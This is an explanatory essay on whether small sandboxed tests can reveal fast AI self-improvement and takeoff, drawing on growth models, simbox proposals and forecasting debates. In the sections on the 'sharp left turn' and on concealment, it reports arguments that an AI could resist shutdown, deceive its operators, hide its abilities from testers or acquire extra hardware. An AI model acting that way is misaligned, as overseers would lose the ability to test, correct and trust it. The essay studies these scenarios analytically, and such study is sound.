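# What small-scale tests can show about fast self-improvement and sudden AI takeoff

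## What takeoff means and what a scaled-down test leaves out

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it will happen and how long it would last. The question has become practical because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025. Participants confirmed that the leading AI companies use their best models to help build better ones, often before releasing them to the public.

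If better models are also better at this work, each improvement could speed up the next. Nobody can stage a takeoff, so researchers run scaled-down tests in which AI agents rewrite small programs, train small models, or spend a few hours on a research problem. How much researchers can learn about the real process from such a test depends on what its designers left out to make it small.

### Good's argument and where it can fail

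The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke this argument into three steps: AI reaches human level, then surpasses the most intelligent human, then is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step, but it assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis.

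The outcome depends heavily on that assumption. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it could, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

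For the same reason, full automation of AI research does not by itself imply an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two things that could prevent one. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, as has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Or another input, such as chips for experiments or good data, may run short while the supply of artificial researchers grows.

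Yudkowsky (2013) described an extreme version of the first possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and called it the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose performance grows only with the base-10 logarithm of effort. A million units of effort then produce 6 units of improvement. Putting those 6 units back into the effort raises the improvement only to about 6.000003, even though the loop is complete and has no human in it.

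Full automation may also never arrive. Toner and colleagues describe one model in which AI speeds up some research tasks but the remaining tasks limit the overall pace, and another in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In the second model, research might move very fast with people still central to it.

### Four claims that people run together

People arguing about takeoff mix up four claims, each of which can be true without the ones after it: that feedback exists, that it is strong enough to sustain an acceleration, that progress will be fast, and that progress will be discontinuous.

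Few people dispute that feedback exists. It means only that today's output becomes an input to tomorrow's production, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is arguably true of most technologies. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim, because growth must speed up with no increase in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The models in the same paper track algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power ("compute", for short) a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Acceleration sustains itself when a one percent gain in this efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than one percent. Even then, it may not last. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency, and then progress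 from that source ends. Researchers call it a software intelligence explosion when the acceleration comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

A process can sustain itself and still be slow, as Yudkowsky illustrated with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the neutron count kept climbing. Because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay, the count took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky was not arguing that AI resembles uranium, but AI development also has delays, such as the time needed to train a large model or build a chip factory, and we cannot infer their length from the strength of the feedback.

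Writers also disagree about what counts as fast. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, describes a fast takeoff as one that takes perhaps days or even hours. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be ten to a hundred times faster than the Industrial Revolution. A reasonable middle course is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less.

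Fast progress can be smooth. Chalmers quotes a sketch that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later disowned as a forecast. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Five doublings take just under four years and multiply speed by 32. If physical limits did not intervene, all the later doublings would fit into the next month and a half. This path has no jumps, and anyone who noticed that each doubling took half as long as the one before could have predicted the rest. An observer who watched only the first two years would have seen one doubling and no sign of acceleration.

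Real forecasts can be smooth in this way too. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the path predicted by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. That is fast by ordinary standards, but too slow to be a takeoff of months.

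A discontinuous takeoff includes a jump larger than expected from the earlier trend, but it can still be slow. For example, models might gain about the same amount of ability every year for decades, except for one year when a new training method delivers five years' worth of gains in a single release. That jump would break the trend, but the whole takeoff would still last decades. *Takeoff* lists new training methods as a possible cause of such a break and gives nuclear weapons as a precedent, since they raised explosive power far above the earlier trend. It also notes that such breaks have been rare in the history of technology.

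These claims need different evidence. A single round of improvement can show that feedback exists. To learn whether the feedback sustains an acceleration, an experimenter has to compare several rounds while holding outside inputs constant. Testing a claim about speed also requires including the real delays, which small tests usually leave out. Discontinuity is even harder to test, because we would expect a smooth record whether or not a jump was coming.

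### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

"Recursive self-improvement", the phrase people most often use for all this, has no settled meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that everyone who uses it means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but that they agree on nothing beyond that. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened yet.

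A single author can use "recursive self-improvement" both ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions going back to Good and quotes Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, who separates a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies' productivity starts to compound. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues stopped using it as a technical term.

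The most useful definition for judging tests lies between these extremes. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps improve itself or its successors. People may still take part, but the improved system must do the next round of improvement. Many experiments given this label stop before that round.

### How developers build a model, and what the research consists of

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and train the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This stage, called pretraining, can take months on thousands of chips. In later stages, the model learns from example answers and from practice on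 tasks such as coding problems, where a grader scores its attempts and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to high scores.

The finished model turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the code around the model that runs its search, memory and tools. The harness passes files to the model, executes the commands it writes, and keeps notes between steps. An AI system can therefore improve itself by rewriting its harness, which may take minutes and leaves the weights unchanged, or by training new weights, which is slower and more expensive.

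AI research is the search for better ways to do any of this, by having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. If a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would help, someone has to write the code, train one small model on the old mix and another on the new one, and then decide whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with most of the ideas, do most of the judging and divide up the available compute, while research engineers do most of the coding and run most of the experiments. The research also needs people to raise money, hire staff, and buy and manage hardware.

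AI companies themselves rely on scaled-down tests in nearly all their research. Experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than to do final training runs, made up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Six ways to shrink the process

A test of self-improvement can be smaller than the real process in at least six respects, and each removes something different.

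- Model size. Small models are cheap to train, so most experiments use them, and this removes any improvement whose value depends on scale. In one Anthropic project AI agents designed their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-sized models.

- Compute. A small budget removes the contest for chips between a growing population of AI researchers and the experiments they want to run. In a company that contest could set the pace of the whole process. A test with one agent and a few chips of its own never gets near it.

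- Task length. Short tasks remove the months over which a project accumulates both knowledge and mistakes. Toner and colleagues think that a high degree of automation would probably require AI systems to complete, reliably, work that takes people several months or longer. They add that tests underrepresent "messy" tasks, with vague goals, a great deal of background to absorb and no clear measure of success, because clean tasks are easier to write and to grade.

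- Number of agents. A test with one agent or a handful removes the division of labor among thousands of copies and the spread of discoveries, or errors, from one copy to the next. The numbers in real scenarios are large. One definition in Cunningham's collection, from Davidson and Tom Houlden, has 30 AI systems in place of every human researcher at a company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That comes to 900 times the original amount of thinking.

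- Parts of the loop held fixed. When people choose the goal, write the grader or keep the same model in every round, the test loses some or all of the compounding. Anthropic has a standard exercise in which its model Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and the faster code does not go on to train the next Claude. A fixed grader brings a further difficulty, since a system can get better at pleasing the grader without getting better at the work. Experimenters guard against this with a held-out test, on tasks or data that the system never saw while it was improving.

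- Contact with the outside world. A sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from everything else, removes the exchange with the economy through which a real AI project gets money, chips and data. Better models earn revenue, and revenue buys more chips. Yudkowsky's version of the fast scenario has the AI buying, or stealing, access to far more hardware than it started with.

These cuts bias a test in different directions, so its result can't serve as a lower bound on a real takeoff. Holding the model fixed removes a source of acceleration, and so does sealing off the economy. But the sealed sandbox also keeps out obstacles such as local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues found had ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Clean, short tasks with an automatic grader are probably easier for AI than the average day's work in a research group,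 so they may overstate its ability. Most experiments make several of these cuts at once, and the net error could be in either direction.

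## Arguments over whether a test world could show a takeoff

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes avoiding several of these cuts by putting AI agents in a complete simulated world, where they grow up among other agents, compete with them and can end up ruling it. Cannell called such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. He wanted it mainly for testing alignment, which he defined as the degree to which one agent steers the world toward where other agents would steer it if they could. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and Cannell thought advanced AI, which he considered probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, should be tested this way too. Chalmers had earlier made a similar proposal, which he called a leakproof singularity.

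The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model, which takes the agents' typed commands and describes what happens next. A richer one would resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be a lifelike fantasy world. Magic stands in for technology and gives the agents a hard intellectual puzzle with practical rewards. Designers can include spells that correspond to nuclear weapons or nanotechnology without waiting for the simulated society to industrialize.

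A full run ends when one agent has enough power to decide the fate of its world. That agent can give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or keep permanent power at their expense. Human judges score the agents' conduct and can inspect their thoughts. The score means little if the agent believes that someone is judging it, so Cannell worried about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so designers should write belief systems without such rewards.

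The agents' ignorance would also keep them contained, because they would grow up in a low-tech world with no concept of a computer or a simulation. Cannell compared them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato and even then would pose almost no risk of escape.

Cannell expected simbox testing to add little cost. If developers need N training runs to find a good design and do them all in simboxes, they pay for only one extra run, on real-world data. He estimated that this final run would take about 10²⁵ operations, based on a brain-sized model using 10¹⁶ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years of experience. At 2022 prices, that came to less than $10 million.

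### The potion

A simbox could easily show an agent gaining power, but a reader commenting on the post asked how it could show an agent gaining intelligence. Suppose an agent in a fantasy world brews a potion that makes it twice as smart. The testers can give the agent a stronger sword arm by changing a number, but to make it smarter they have to run a smarter program on their real computers.

The testers could give the agent more compute. Researchers have measured how performance rises with compute, so the testers would know roughly how much to add. But the first AI systems at human level will probably need nearly all the compute their developers can get, which leaves little to spare. The testers could instead give the agent a better algorithm, but if they had one, they would already have used it to build the agent.

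The objection rests on four premises:

- Much of a fast takeoff would come from better algorithms.
- A simulated agent gets smarter only if the testers run a smarter program.
- The testers have already given it the best algorithm they know.
- An agent inside the sealed world cannot discover a better algorithm that also works outside it.

If all four hold, the testers cannot show any part of a takeoff that goes beyond their own knowledge. Letting the agents do real AI research inside the simulation could avoid this limit, but the commenter thought it would defeat the purpose. For the agents' results to work in our world, their world would have to resemble ours closely, and they would learn exactly what Cannell wanted to keep from them. Replacing AI research with magic would keep that knowledge from them, but an agent's discovery of an intelligence spell would not help the testers write the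 corresponding program.

Testers could also start with weaker agents, for example by building them with a five-year-old algorithm and using today's best one as the potion. Cannell suggested something similar when he replied that designers could put new algorithms into later simboxes, or upgrade agents in the middle of a run. Such a test might usefully show how an agent behaves when its intelligence suddenly doubles. But it could not show whether AI can improve itself, or how fast, because the testers choose how strong the potion is and when the agent drinks it.

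Cannell mainly replied that there is probably little growth of this kind to show. He argued that the brain is already close to the most efficient design that physics allows, so an AI that matches it will have used up most of the possible algorithmic gains. He also argued that chips are approaching their physical limits. If both claims are right, a very rapid takeoff is very unlikely. One reader of *Blog post review*, a later discussion of the proposal, disagreed. This reader thought that an AI that programs much better than people do has a good chance of getting much more intelligence from the same compute.

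In case large gains did remain, Cannell proposed that agents that passed their tests could "graduate" and help to design better AI and better simboxes in the real world. No agent would do AI research inside a simbox, so the simbox would stay sealed, but the self-improvement would happen outside the test. Each new design could still go through a simbox before release, which would turn the takeoff into a series of tested steps. Cannell expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience. Many copies learning in parallel could gather it a hundred times faster, in about ten weeks. Only a few tests of that length would fit into a takeoff that lasts months.

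The commenter also doubted the estimate of how much computing the test would need. Developers can train language models quickly, the commenter argued, because people have already written the text. Sealed agents cannot read most of that text, so the testers would have to recreate the process that produced it, and the computing needed would be closer to that for simulating a civilization than a single mind. Cannell answered that the agents would learn from their own lives in the simulated world, and that a world rich enough for this, with its own history and books, was already easy to make.

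Both considered a very fast takeoff unlikely given the evidence at the time, and the commenter still wanted people to build simboxes. But in 2022 nobody had measured the returns to an AI system's work on its own algorithms. If those returns turned out to be high, which would make a fast takeoff more likely, the commenter concluded that simboxes would be a poor guide to what followed. For that case, the commenter preferred to look for goals that mathematicians could show to be safe across huge gains in ability, and for ways to keep AI from improving itself so quickly.

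### What changed when agents began to do real research

Developers have since done what Cannell and the commenter both ruled out. They train models on much of the internet, including discussions of AI, simulation and sandbox tests, and then have those models do real machine-learning research in sandboxes, as in the Anthropic projects described earlier. In a later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell still called simulation his main hope but saw no sign of the world coordinating on it.

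The testers therefore no longer have to supply the better algorithm. When an agent in a sandbox finds a faster way to train a small model, the method is real and the testers can measure the gain. In principle, they can also use the method to build the next agent and check whether that agent finds more improvements. They can now run experiments on the returns that nobody could measure in 2022.

The other half of the dilemma has held up better. These sandboxes limit an agent's connections but not its knowledge, and people run them so they can use the results outside them. Even the limits on connections are hard to enforce, and test environments meant to be sealed have more than once turned out not to be. The sandboxes also lack Cannell's precaution against agents that expect a judge, since a model that has read about such tests may recognize that it is in one.

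His claim about the brain remains open. Agents that find better algorithms show that current ones can be improved, but current ones may still be far worse than the brain's.

The commenter's conclusion also still holds, though for a different reason. A sandbox can now contain real self-improvement, but only as much as its compute allows. To show that a new algorithm improves the most capable models, experimenters have to train one of those models with it, and they have to repeat this for each round of improvement they want to show. A test big enough to show a whole takeoff would itself be a takeoff. With any smaller test, they have to infer how strong systems will behave from results on weaker ones.

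### From weak systems to strong ones

An earlier critic of Cannell's idea used the example of a self-driving car to explain why this inference might fail. Suppose its designers train it in a simulator where the other cars follow fixed paths. On a real road it may be bad at negotiating for space, but it will still drive more or less as it did in the simulator, because it acts as if the real world contained only what it learned about in training. A more intelligent system would notice what the simulator had left out, find actions that were not available there, and perhaps take them.

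In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, bases a forecast on this kind of failure. He describes a fictional company that trains its AI in many games and simulated environments. The AI pursues the goals its operators describe in English. It allows certain characters to remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral dilemmas correctly. Then its abilities begin to work far outside the settings it trained in, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its good behavior breaks down. It begins to resist shutdown, and to deceive its operators when that helps. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn".

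Soares expects it because training affects abilities and goals differently. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that has learned some of them tends to learn the rest. No equally strong pressure moves its goals toward what people want. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex, which led them to reproduce as long as they could not reason about reproduction. When humans became able to reason about it, they did not make it their goal, and they invented condoms.

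Soares thinks recursive self-improvement is one way the turn could happen but is not required for it, so an experiment could correctly find no self-improvement and still miss the turn. He expects alignment test results to look good just before the turn and to improve from one model to the next, which would give people a false sense of security. He admits that, as a result, people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He could change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he could not specify those thresholds in advance.

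*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than ability does. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. One commenter on the review argued that abilities will probably grow smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and add what was missing before they train the next. The commenter added that the argument might fail for recursive self-improvement, especially with no human in the loop. Byrnes replied, admitting he was being uncharitable, that the commenter's argument amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there has not been one yet.

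Christiano had already made a more general argument for gradual change, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it. Christiano wrote that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. In his view, economic growth would pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. If he is right, testers who examine every new model will see a weaker form of each dangerous ability first. Just before the takeoff, they would find systems that could already do most of what it requires, and AI would already have visibly changed the world.

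Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he did not think the rest of the argument followed, because a design can have nearly all of the technology and almost none of the effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players at Go, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech", as Yudkowsky put it, but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment.

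Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution did not select for the kind of usefulness that builds power plants, so usefulness could rise sharply while the traits under selection changed gradually. Because AI developers do aim for usefulness, he expected their progress in it to be smoother. Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance. In his view, evolution had still shown that a small design change can add many abilities at once, and nothing guarantees that AI developers will find only the modest improvements first.

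The weaker version could also arrive too late to help. Yudkowsky pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago, there was a pile that fell just short of one. An hour's warning might be enough for testers who track the right quantity and know its critical value, but they would need a theory to identify both.

Yudkowsky's most awkward point for testers is that an AI might hide what it is doing. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its activity has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide all of it has reason to act, so a small difference in ability leads to opposite behavior. Even earlier, a weaker system might start to avoid whatever its operators mark as bad, and they would probably praise it for that. In a story he offered as one possibility among many, a company's AI rebuilds itself, the excited developers give it ten times the compute, and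 the resulting system works out that it should hide its abilities from them. On his account, testers would see modest abilities and good behavior just before takeoff, and the economy would be growing at its normal rate.

Concealment makes poor test results less trustworthy than good ones. If an agent makes a training program run twice as fast, and a held-out test confirms it, the agent can do at least that much, whatever its motives. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have been trying. Tests of this kind are therefore more reliable for detecting a dangerous ability than for ruling one out. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about trends is easier to study, since researchers can check how often abilities have jumped as models grew.

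### A kind of AI that the tests leave out

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) disputes an assumption behind the arguments so far, that the tests examine the kind of AI that will eventually take off. He predicts that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm like the human cortex's, which nobody has found yet. He thinks that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. The new kind of AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from scratch. AlphaZero took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human player, but very little more to take far beyond it.

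Byrnes's estimates are extreme even among people who expect a fast takeoff. He guesses that training a human-level system of the new kind would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022, and maybe a couple of weeks. Progress from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known takeoff scenario. He expects that progress to take zero to two calendar years, and he does not rule out it happening in a single training run. Recursive self-improvement could shorten this a little, but his forecast does not depend on it.

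On this view, tests of language models just before takeoff could have any result, because language models would be the wrong system to test. If anyone bothered to test the new kind of AI, it would look like a toy, less impressive than the language models already on the market. Those tests could also mislead because such an AI would keep learning, so it might fail to understand something during a test and figure it out later. Byrnes concludes that researchers need to work out their sandbox protocols before the new kind of AI seems relevant.

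One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* repeated Christiano's argument that a weaker, less efficient version of the new algorithm should come first, and would probably need an enormous amount of compute to be useful. Developers might combine it with language models, making it part of existing trends. In that case it would be developed in the same big data centers as today's models, and the companies' ordinary tests might catch it. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive work but then holds it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further research. He cannot think what that would be.

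It also matters how much the new kind of AI would differ from today's models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, treats the history of AI as a family tree. Language models descend from the neural networks of the 1950s, through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer, the network design they still use, in 2017. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks too, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. If it branches off late, we should be able to learn a fair amount about it from tests on today's models. Byrnes's forecast depends on an early branch, or at least on a learning algorithm different enough that the measured relationship between compute and ability no longer applies.

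Byrnes has since adjusted his view of language models, but not his forecast. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he said that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He also stopped using the word "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some respects while being stuck in others. To explain where he thinks they are stuck, he described a test world of his own, in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual environment to explore but no new training data. Humans in the same position invented science, technology and the world economy. Byrnes does not believe that the models would keep building on their own discoveries, because these would stay in the text they were working with and never become part of their weights.

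To get around this, one commenter suggested having a million copies of a model each gather a week of experience to train their successor. Byrnes replied that training models on their own conclusions might work a little at first, but that the models would then lock in their mistakes, build on them and get dumber over time. Another commenter thought the outcome might be quite different if the models ran experiments and trained on results they had checked against the world.

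Small experiments can test Byrnes's account of what language models lack. If each model trains on its predecessor's checked discoveries and the gains continue for many rounds, that account is probably wrong. If the gains stop, he may be right, or the experiment may have been too small. Neither result would show how fast an algorithm that nobody has discovered could take off.

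## What growth models say a small test has to measure

After running several rounds of self-improvement, experimenters have to judge whether the gains are dying out or building up. Economists have long studied a similar problem in human research. Their growth models show which number determines the outcome and why it is hard to measure on a small scale.

### From the Jones equation to a feedback loop

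Most recent models of a software intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

improvement rate = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the new people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If the staff is fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing at a steady pace only because the number of researchers has grown too.

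Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the equation. A now appears twice, and the exponents add up:

improvement rate ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1−β+λ)

The new exponent is the feedback strength, E = 1 − β + λ. When A rises by one percent, the improvement rate rises by E percent. E is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1.

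The ratio r is useful because researchers can estimate it from historical data, before any loop closes. When both L and A grow steadily, A doubles r times for each doubling of L. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches infinite progress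 eight months from the start.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce. Progress slows in the version with an r of about 0.6 and accelerates in the one with an r of about 1.7.

Putting A in place of L treats a more efficient AI system as more of the same researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does per unit of compute. Ord also thinks that the usual equation describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound,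 since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. But it is a lower bound only if the systems can already do every part of the research. Showing that an agent can modify itself to need less compute does not show that it can do tasks it used to fail.

### Adding up the loops

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms and more training compute make an AI system more capable, and a more capable system speeds up the search for better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and E is the sum of the strengths of all the loops.

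Suppose a one percent gain in efficiency raises ability by 0.5 percent, and a one percent gain in ability raises the improvement rate by 0.8 percent. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Past discoveries also directly make the next discovery easier or harder, which is the 1 − β in the Jones equation. If 1 − β is 0.5, E is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9. One weak link can make the loop much weaker. If research depended so much on scarce chips that a one percent gain in ability raised the improvement rate by only 0.2 percent, the loop's strength would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

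An experiment on one link cannot measure E. When an agent speeds up a training program by 30 percent, the experimenters learn how much one model can do on one kind of task. To estimate an elasticity, they have to give the same work to at least two models of different ability and compare the results. They also have to find out how much the faster program improves the next model, and whether that model is any better at research.

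### How little a short test can tell

If E is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models literally expects this. Something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, would limit growth before then.

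The growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). If E is 0.9, one doubling of A lowers the growth rate to 0.93 times its starting value. If E is 1.1, one doubling raises it to 1.07 times its starting value. After ten doublings, when A is about a thousand times its starting value, these factors are 0.5 and 2.

The next table shows how A grows in each case. All three cases start at a rate that would double A in six months, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of recent progress in AI software.

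| Time since start | E = 0.9 | E = 1.0 | E = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 times | 4 times | 4.4 times |
| 2 years | 12 times | 16 times | 26 times |
| 3 years | 32 times | 64 times | 216 times |
| 5 years | 194 times | 1,024 times | about 135,000 times |

The path with E at 1.1 reaches infinity after a little over seven years, by which time the path with E at 0.9 has grown about a thousandfold. In the first year, however, all three look like ordinary fast progress. Most experiments cover fewer doublings than that first year, and their errors are large. If experimenters compare growth rates before and after a single doubling and get the ratio wrong by 10 percent, their estimate of E is off by about 0.14, enough to confuse 0.9 with 1.1. Over ten doublings, the same error shifts the estimate by only 0.014. Experimenters therefore need many rounds, or systems that differ enormously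 in efficiency, and small experiments rarely have either.

A fizzle can also be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. To judge whether the next year will be dangerous, an observer needs to know the starting speed as well as whether E is above 1.

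Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes a similar point with a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology, that compares how strongly a gain in AI ability speeds up later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below. In the basic model, more chips and more staff speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress does not prove that a self-amplifying loop exists. Slow progress does not rule one out, because just above the threshold the amplification is too weak to notice.

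### How long a round takes

The equations so far assume that each improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, each round of improvement takes time, and Ord argues that this changes the kind of growth we should expect.

Suppose each round adds A² to A, starting from 2. A grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and is more than three million after the fourth round, but it is still finite. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity halfway through the first round, before a real system could have finished a single successor. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Even adding the same small amount in every round is then enough. But if the rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, A stays finite at every finite time, however much each round adds.

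Burtsev finds a similar limit. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, a small gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten that delay or raise the reproduction number.

Eth and Davidson discuss training time as one of the main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, since each new generation might take months to train. They answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. This would help for a while, but Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time per round close to zero.

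A round of self-improvement usually takes far less time in a sandbox than it could at any company, especially when the agent only rewrites its harness. We may therefore learn something about a real takeoff from the gain per round, but not from the gain per hour. To convert the gain per round into a gain per hour for a real takeoff, we need to know how long design, training and checking would take at full scale.

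### Why a correct measurement may not last

Even if an experiment runs for many rounds and correctly measures E as 1.2, the value may be different a few doublings later. The exponents in the Jones equation are constants, but Cunningham and colleagues see no reason why they should stay constant. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the other parts become the bottleneck.

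They illustrate this with a system that consists of two algorithms, both necessary, whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts, the efficiency of the whole follows from

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If the two parts each use 50 units of compute at first and AI improves only the second, the first doubling of that part's efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75, so overall efficiency rises by a third. The next doubling adds 20 percent and the one after that 11 percent. Even if the second part used no compute, the first would still use 50 units, so improving the second part alone can at most double overall efficiency. A test of only the second part would show its efficiency doubling each time but would not show that the overall gains were shrinking.

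In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to speed. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Automating 90 percent of AI research, measured by the time people now spend on it, therefore allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99 percent allows at most a hundredfold one. Both figures assume that the remaining work stays the same and that people can spend all their time on it.

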